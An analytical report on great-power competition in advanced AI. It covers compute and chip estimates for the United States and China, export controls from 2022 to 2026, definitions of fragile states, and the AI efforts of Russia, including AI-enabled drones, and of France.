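# Competition between the great powers in advanced AI: effects on the balance of power, the international order and fragile states

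## What states are competing for, and the terms of the debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a major field of rivalry between states. Governments want the most capable systems because they expect them to bring economic growth, better weapons and intelligence, stronger cyber capabilities, and influence over countries that will have to get the technology from others. The United States and China are far ahead of Russia, France, Germany and other competitors, and the poorest states are not competing. Some analysts foresee a gradual redistribution of wealth and influence, others a single state that dominates the rest, and others a war or a loss of human control over AI in which no state wins.

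"Advanced AI" covers both the most capable current general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that developers expect to follow. Much of the disagreement comes from writers who have only one of these in mind.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting text and other data, and later at completing tasks that the developers can score. Developers build ever larger models because of what researchers call scaling laws. Segal, a technology analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes these in *The AI Balance of Power* as the idea that performance rises at predictable rates with model size, data and computing power. Segal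 adds that many leaders of AI companies expect these laws to continue to hold, and that other researchers are more sceptical.

Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an H100 chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations (President Trump has since revoked the order). By rough arithmetic, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years for a run of that size. A hundred thousand of them would need about a month, and with their cooling and other equipment they would draw something like 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. At around $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion.

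Like most governments, the American government spends less on AI than private companies do. According to Segal, it put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies spending this money also employ most of the researchers who know how to build the models. American AI power is therefore, to a large extent, the power of a few firms based in the United States.

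Chips are the easiest of these ingredients for a government to withhold. Data and ideas cross borders easily and researchers can emigrate, but few companies can make the best chips, and chips have to be physically shipped. This is why governments rely on export controls, which limit the sale of chips, chip-making tools or models abroad. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds several proposals to treat chips much as governments treat the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb.

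The comparison has limits, because a state can obtain a capable model without building one. It can rent access from a foreign company or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Its companies can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

### AGI and superintelligence

Most of the dramatic predictions concern AI systems more advanced than today's best. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, but definitions differ in ways that matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the most competent humans, well above an ordinary professional. The expert essays collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and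 colleagues, 2025) do not share a definition, but most of them define AGI as having human-level or better performance on tasks that matter, a broad range of abilities, and some degree of autonomy.

The threshold for AGI is so loosely defined that people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI exists. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They note that forecasts have since moved much earlier, and that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived.

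Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs. It could follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the work of building their successors. Some writers believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Others expect power to depend more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, a government or an army. On that view, a country with the second-best models could come out ahead if it used them better.

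### The vocabulary of power politics

A great power is a state strong enough to shape world politics well beyond its own region. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, Austria, Britain, Prussia, Russia and France largely settled the borders of Europe among themselves, and the smaller states had to accept the result. A middle power has real resources and influence but is not strong enough to do this. Segal classes Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and the European Union as middle powers in AI.

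The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and technological strength among states. When Prussia defeated France and united Germany in 1871, it created a state in the middle of Europe that soon outgrew its neighbours. By 1907 Britain, France and Russia had put aside their colonial quarrels and drawn together, mainly because of Germany. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts since Thucydides have regarded such shifts as a cause of war. Thucydides thought that Sparta fought Athens because it feared the growth of Athenian power. This is close to what scholars now call preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Such shifts are harder to judge in AI. Spies and satellites can count planes and missiles, but nobody has a reliable measure of AI capability, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about which of them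 is ahead.

The international order is the set of rules, institutions and habits that govern dealings between states. The usual example is the one the United States led in building after 1945. Nate Haken, in the Fund for Peace's *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024*, describes it as an effort to manage conflict through multilateral institutions, shared norms, collective security and trade. He concedes that powerful countries benefited disproportionately and that the principles had exceptions.

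A security dilemma arises when what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build missile defences around Moscow. American planners worried that their missiles would no longer get through, and put several warheads on each one. Soviet planners then did the same. Both sides wanted to protect a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, and each could describe every step it took as defensive.

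### Fragile and failed states

A fragile state is one whose government has little capacity to keep order, provide services or withstand shocks. In a failed state, the extreme case, the government no longer controls much of its territory or performs basic functions. The standard example is Somalia after its central government collapsed in 1991. It is hard to say which less extreme cases count as fragile, and the organisations that list fragile states use different methods.

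Until 2026, the World Bank published a single annual list of fragile and conflict-affected countries. The last, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, put 21 countries and territories under conflict, including Sudan, Myanmar, Haiti and Ukraine, and another 17 under institutional and social fragility, including Chad, Libya, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Since July 2026 the Bank has kept two lists, which its *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) explains. The conflict list covers the 24 countries where at least 20% of people live in districts with elevated deaths from conflict. The other list, which can include some of the same countries, covers those that qualify for the Bank's grants and cheapest loans and score below 3.0 on its own rating of policies and institutions.

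The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, uses a broader measure of fragility. Its *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage it, and scores 56 indicators covering areas from the economy and the environment to security and health. It places 61 countries and territories, with a quarter of the world's population and 72% of its extreme poor, in its two worst categories. Sudan, Yemen, Afghanistan and Somalia are all in the worst, "extreme" fragility. According to the OECD's *Multidimensional Fragility Dashboard*, the cut-offs follow natural breaks in the data, so whether a country is listed depends partly on how the others score.

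The best-known ranking is the Fragile States Index, published by the Fund for Peace, a non-governmental organisation in Washington. The 2024 edition ranks 179 countries, with Somalia, Sudan and South Sudan as the most fragile. Russia is 48th most fragile, tied with Djibouti, which suggests that "great power" and "fragile" are not opposites.

Whether Ukraine counts as a fragile state depends on how fragility is measured. The World Bank put it on its conflict list for fiscal 2026 and the Fund for Peace ranked it the 22nd most fragile country, but the OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) rates its overall fragility as medium to low because its institutions and society have held up under invasion. Anyone asking whether AI will help or harm "fragile states" should therefore specify which list they mean.

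The phrase "failed state" has fallen out of favour. The Fund for Peace published a *Failed States Index* from 2005 and renamed it in 2014. Hendry (2014), in *Fragile States Index 2014*, admitted that the organisation had never meant to call any listed country failed, and had kept the name because it attracted attention. The main objection to the phrase is that it sorts states into pass and fail and makes failure sound final, when state capacity is a matter of degree and can recover. The Strategist's *Terminology twist* reported this as the reason for the new name. The OECD now avoids any such label, which many consider "politically insensitive and binary".

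Criticism continued after the name changed. Good Authority's *Is ranking failed or fragile states a futile business?* (2014) reported complaints from academics about unclear metrics, a Western bias and a poor record of prediction. ACLED, a project that collects data on political violence, pointed out that the 2014 index rated Malawi as more fragile than Libya, and called indexing fragility largely futile. The World Bank's new conflict list relies entirely on ACLED's data. It is arguably better than a composite score because it counts one thing and anyone can check the count, but it leaves out weak states that are at peace.

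### Where the language of a race came from

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for AI. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many in Washington read this as a challenge. On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in a televised lesson that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Journalists have quoted that line ever since, but they less often mention that he also called a monopoly undesirable and said that Russia, if it led, would share what it knew.

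The American version came later and was more specific. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues record that by September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

These statements describe different contests. The State Council wanted a leading industry, Putin was talking about world power in general, and the commission wanted one particular technology before China had it. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whose 2025 article Kreps and colleagues cite, counted five races between the United States and China alone. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the idea that both countries are racing to build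 it reflects the American debate more than Chinese policy.

### Why "arms race" fits badly

Many scholars go further and object to the comparison with weapons. Hatz found broad agreement in the literature that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the economy. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which has one use, a model that finds flaws in software can serve a bank, a hospital or an army, and most of its paying customers will be civilians.

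A state in an arms race can roughly judge its position by counting weapons, but a lead in a general-purpose technology such as AI may be worth little to a country that uses it badly. Two countries can also both grow richer from AI, which they could not do by building more missiles. The usual remedy for an arms race, a treaty with inspections, is much harder to write for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so nearly identical in function, that inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

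Hatz notes that scholars do accept that an arms race could take place over AI in weapons and command systems. The objection also weakens if superintelligence would really let one state impose its will on the rest. Rivals would then have reason to fear it as they would a weapon, whatever its other uses. Rendall and colleagues use the term "AI arms race" largely for this reason, and two of the three dangers they describe, being overtaken and triggering a war, are familiar from past arms races. The term may fairly describe how frightened governments behave, even though it describes the technology poorly.

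Most attention goes to who gains power from AI, which depends on how long a lead lasts and whether it turns into military strength. The effect on the international order depends on the same things and on whether a state that believes it is falling behind decides to attack or to negotiate. The weakest states have almost no say in this competition. AI might give their governments abilities they have never had, or it might widen the gap between them and everyone else.

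## What the United States and China each lead in

The United States is well ahead of China in computing power, chip design, private investment and AI revenue. China has more electricity and far more industrial robots, and it educates more of the world's best AI researchers, though many of them leave. Most of the figures for China are estimates by outsiders.

### Computing power

The best current estimate, from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch worked this out mainly from customs records. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that this is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan and appear in trade statistics when they leave. The American share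 of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls.

Earlier estimates relied on lists of known computing clusters. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) warned that its figures for China were lower bounds. Customs data do not depend on what companies disclose, but they do not reliably capture smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's compute. They also show where chips are but not who uses them, and Chinese firms rent a lot of computing power abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* therefore compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is, and still finds that the US total is about six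 or seven times as large.

The world's new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, it grows sevenfold in about two years. The United States has seven times as much compute as China, so China has roughly what the United States had two years ago. The gap between the two countries' best models may be different.

### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips behind the American lead, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also rated about seven times as powerful, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% if Huawei's output is at the high end of Epoch's range and Nvidia's is at the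 low end. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Even this understates the American lead, because Nvidia has American competitors. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

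Epoch arrived at the Huawei figure by counting memory. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and Huawei cannot get enough. Epoch AI added up what each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory
- 430,000 older chips with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025
- 240,000 new chips with Chinese HBM
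- 80,000 new chips with smuggled HBM

About a third of the year's production depends on foreign memory, and Epoch assumes the stockpile runs out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's own plans. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 is also very close to the 805,000 given by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. I give this second match less weight because the two estimates are not independent. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, explains that Epoch's sales data for Huawei draw on outside analysts.

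Manufacturing is the other constraint. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring more chips together, 384 in one system against 72 in an Nvidia rack. Huawei may also be competitive on price for some purposes, such as generating text, where memory bandwidth is often the limit. If the best Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though less than a third of the arithmetic. But Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they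 can get them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. It bases these estimates on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. The estimated capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

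China is planning larger projects. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's best Ascend 950 chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. On Epoch's figures, that is half of the chips of this type that Huawei will make in 2026, but they would provide only as much computing power as about 80,000 H100s. Hart also reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, backed by $532 billion of planned investment. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so if the ministry counts operations in the usual way, the target equals about 10 million H100s. Nvidia will ship more than twice that capacity in 2026.

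### Dependence on Taiwan

The United States leads in designing chips, but most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan. According to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity to make the most complex logic chips. The American share in 2022 was zero, though TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona.

Even so, China's economy would suffer more from a cut in chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace where chips go and model the loss of Taiwan's output. A confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry, described in a post on SemiWiki, also found that American output could fall by 11% and China's by more.

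These figures cover whole economies. In AI, the United States would probably lose more than China if Taiwan's factories stopped producing, because Nvidia and Google would lose most of their supply, while Huawei increasingly gets its processors from SMIC, on the mainland. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that American dependence on Taiwan gives China a potential advantage, and that Washington would generally have no good options if China took control of the island. The Chinese government would have a strong reason to leave Taiwan's factories alone if it cared mainly about growth, but a weaker one if it cared mainly about the balance of AI power.

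China also has leverage over the chip supply chain. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China provides just over 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy, but has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors.

### Money, electricity and researchers

Private investment in AI is about 12 times larger in the United States than in China, according to a commentary from King's College London. Segal puts the American total at $109 billion for 2024, so this ratio implies only about $9 billion in China. Comparing private investment alone overstates the American lead, because the Chinese state does much of the investing itself. Its new National Venture Capital Guidance Fund is worth about $138 billion, although the fund also covers semiconductors, quantum computing and other technologies.

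The United States clearly leads in AI revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Revenue helps pay for the next generation of chips, so with less of it, Chinese firms depend more on the state or on parent companies that earn their money from other businesses.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and adds new capacity much faster. The government's Eastern Data, Western Compute programme moves data centres to western regions where power is cheap, and Inner Mongolia alone has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. China needs the extra power because its chips are less efficient. Computing at Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent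 before cooling, whereas an H100 needs about 1.5 with cooling included. But cheap electricity is of limited use to a country short of chips. China's electricity advantage would matter much more if Huawei solved its memory problem, or if American companies ran out of places to build data centres. Rhodium Group notes a growing backlash against them in the United States.

The best-known figures on AI researchers come from MacroPolo, a former American think tank that traced the careers of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% were working in the United States and 28% in China. The American lead in talent therefore depends heavily on immigration, including from China. These data are four years old, and the share working in China had been rising.

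### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States began broad controls on AI chip sales to China in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the department tightened the limits in October 2023. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing worldwide, with different rules for different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

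Trump's policy on AI chip sales to China has changed direction several times. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts that the administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with earlier limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. China had meanwhile cut off supplies of rare earths and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume chip sales to get them back, according to SemiAnalysis. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, apparently to help domestic chipmakers, the American think tank IFP reported. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for the country. McGuire opposed the decision, arguing that Huawei could not catch up by itself.

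The approvals allowed a large reopening of chip sales to China. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports, using a congressional committee's figures for December 2025 to May 2026, that Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips would roughly match Huawei's entire output for 2026.

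Few of Nvidia's H200 chips seem to have reached China. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was as much an obstacle as Washington. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in the first deliveries in August, case by case, and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

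The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just stepped down in a scandal over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. (He was back by early December.) BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, then issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

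- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Lutnick considers these countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for diversion, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports.
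- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally repealed.

Nvidia can still sell the H200 to China under a licensing rule from January 2026, but it cannot sell its best chips there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). But in *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect more legislation from Congress, and point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

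Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, argue that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that the United States has little time to use its lead in compute. Huang and others reply that controls push China towards self-reliance, and that keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology is better. Rhodium Group modelled both policies. If the United States enforced strict controls and withdrew the H200 licences, its advantage in compute would reach 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it would be 5 to 17 times, depending on how fast China expanded its own chip production. If the United States instead let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, the advantage would be 3 to 5 times by 2030. The ranges meet at 5, so a successful Chinese chip industry could remove most of the difference between the two policies. Epoch's work on memory suggests that this is unlikely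 before 2030.

### Two strategies

Private laboratories set the direction of AI development in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build the most capable systems they can, and they sell access to their models. The government helps mainly by restricting China and by leaving the companies fairly free.

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Robots are a large part of this. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

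Chinese companies also release many of their best models with open weights, which lets foreign users adopt them cheaply. As Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, American hardware helps these models spread, because a cloud company that buys Nvidia chips can use them to run a Chinese model. Chinese hardware may come to do the same. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train some.

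### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to do this. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", and attributes this both to the industry's constraints and to Beijing's priorities. Which of these is more important affects what China would do with more chips. If it builds cheap, practical models because it lacks chips, it might turn to the frontier as soon as it had enough of them. If its leaders want something else, more chips would not change much.

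Beijing's handling of the H200 is some evidence for the second explanation. The United States had approved chips with about as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026, but Beijing let only a limited number into the mainland, apparently to protect its own industry. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and believed that the first country to build it would dominate the others, would surely have taken the chips. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese companies could still use chips abroad, and Beijing may think it can win a long race only with hardware that Washington cannot cut off.

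Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the goal. DeepSeek's founder has also said he is pursuing AGI. Both companies have far less compute than their American competitors, and as far as outsiders can tell, Beijing has not set up a national programme to make up the difference.

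The main dissent comes from Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip). Späth calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post". The paper's subtitle, "The race that isn't one", refers to the other countries, which can get good enough AI without building frontier models. Späth's claim about the United States and China concerns what is at stake, so it could be true even if Chinese leaders did not believe it. But Späth also observes that open models catch up with the frontier within months, and coming first is worth less if others catch up that quickly.

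On balance, I think the Chinese government is probably not racing to build superintelligence now. This weakens one argument for strict export controls, that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if it slows China's too. But Beijing could change its mind quickly, and American officials who talk about winning a race to superintelligence give it a reason to.

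## Russia, France, Germany and the other contenders

No other country comes close to the United States or China in advanced AI. Russia has its own chatbots but has lost its supply of good chips. France has Europe's leading model developer and surplus electricity. Germany is strong in industrial and military AI, but its best-known language-model company stopped competing with OpenAI in 2024.

### Russia

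Two companies lead Russian AI. Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, an internet company best known for its search engine, makes YandexGPT and Alice AI. Both have large audiences in Russia. Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese article on Russian AI, cites a ranking that puts Yandex's browser, which includes the Alice assistant, at 71 million monthly users. But on a Russian-language site where users rate chatbots, the best Russian model came 25th in late 2025, behind old versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

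Most Russian models start from Chinese ones. Developers can skip most of the work by taking an open-weight model and training it further on Russian text. T-Bank, a private bank that builds its models on Alibaba's Qwen, says this saves up to 90% of the cost, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Yandex also started Alice AI from Qwen, according to its documentation. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five leading Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen.

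Sources disagree about whether Sber's GigaChat is based on a foreign model. The Russia Program includes Sber's models among those reportedly based on Chinese ones, while Sber's developers acknowledge only that DeepSeek's V3 inspired theirs. A company can copy a published design and still train its own parameters, so GigaChat may be the only large Russian model not derived from a foreign one. It failed some fairly basic tasks in Novaya Gazeta's tests.

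A shortage of chips is the main reason for this weakness. Before 2022 Russian firms designed their own processors, Elbrus and Baikal, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. TSMC stopped deliveries after the invasion of Ukraine, stranding more than 300,000 Baikal processors in Taiwan. The Russia Program says that Chinese factories, including SMIC's, will not take over the work because they fear American sanctions. Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war, according to figures in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). Those figures miss some shipments through third countries, but smuggling seems to have shrunk too. Grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews. Baikal's own AI chips are not due until about 2029.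 Sber said in May 2026 that it was looking for Chinese chips, but Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand in China, so Russian buyers may wait years.

Russia is also short of data centres to house chips. Estimates of their total capacity, for all purposes, range from 1.2–1.7 gigawatts (bne IntelliNews) to 2.6 gigawatts (The Russia Program, for 2024). A single American AI site near Memphis already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. Utilities around Moscow, where most AI developers work, are refusing to connect new data centres. Putin has said that new nuclear plants will power more AI computing (NEI Magazine), but they would not solve the chip shortage. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres that made up about 11% of national capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that most services are back, that full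 repairs could take six months, and that Yandex permanently lost 3% of the affected cloud customer data.

Russian companies together have $1.5–2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta will invest at least $635 billion in 2026, which is roughly the Russian companies' total every day.

Many of the people who could have used that money well have left. The Indian think tank Gateway House reports that more than 100,000 technology professionals have emigrated since 2022. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company with a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) argues that Russia's institutions are the deeper problem, because innovators threaten old elites, and the elites win when there are no property rights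 or independent courts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because China also concentrates power in a small circle and lacks independent courts, yet it ranks second in the world in AI. Kiselev's argument explains the emigration better. Nebius could not have won the Microsoft contract from Moscow, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global company wants Russian agencies to have access to its data.

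Russia has nonetheless put AI in its weapons. A drone that recognises targets needs only a small vision model and a palm-sized chip, which is much easier to smuggle than racks of servers. The V2U attack drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in June 2025, uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a Chinese circuit board. Ukrainian officials say that it can search for and select targets by itself, and Russia has reportedly used it in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, says in World Finance's *Russia’s other AI war* that Russia depends on Nvidia chips for military AI.

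On 6 July 2026 another Russian drone with an Nvidia module killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a drone of this kind. Ukrainian investigators believe that its operators programmed in the rough location and that the AI took over on arrival, looking for objects such as propane tanks. According to the Norwegian site Digi.no, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the Nvidia chips the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI. The chip shows that the drone could run such software, but the claim that no human chose the final target depends on the investigators' reconstruction.

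Russia's stated goals have become more modest since Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. In November 2025 he told Sber's annual AI conference that Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. A law he signed in July 2026 creates a category of "sovereign" models, which a Russian developer must control throughout and be able to reproduce fully, and a looser category of "national" models, which may contain foreign open-licence components. Models in both categories must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The looser category suggests that few Russian models could pass the stricter test. United24 Media (2026) reports that Rosneft, the state oil company, had objected to the draft, arguing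 that building models in isolation from the rest of the world was technically unworkable.

Sber also wants to export its AI. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said in June that it was aiming at countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that cannot afford to build their own, and conceded that its systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. The Atlantic Council points out that the law does not say whether these customers would get a copy of the model to run themselves or only access to a service in Russia. Customers using a service in Russia would be exposed to Russian surveillance law.

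Russian businesses are moving to Chinese models. Customers of one large cloud provider, MTS, used 11 times as much output from Chinese models in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). A senior member of parliament said in July that the three countries in the AI race were China, the United States and Russia. But in September the head of Sber, German Gref, and Yandex's director of AI development both acknowledged that Russia was behind the other two (BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026)).

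### France

France has the only European company that still tries to compete across the full range of language models. Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The round was about as large as the whole Russian industry's hardware budget, but small by American standards. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released with open weights in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A cluster of that size would need more than two and a half years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the former reporting threshold set under President Biden. Mistral's selling point is that a bank or ministry can run its models on its own machines, out of reach of American law.

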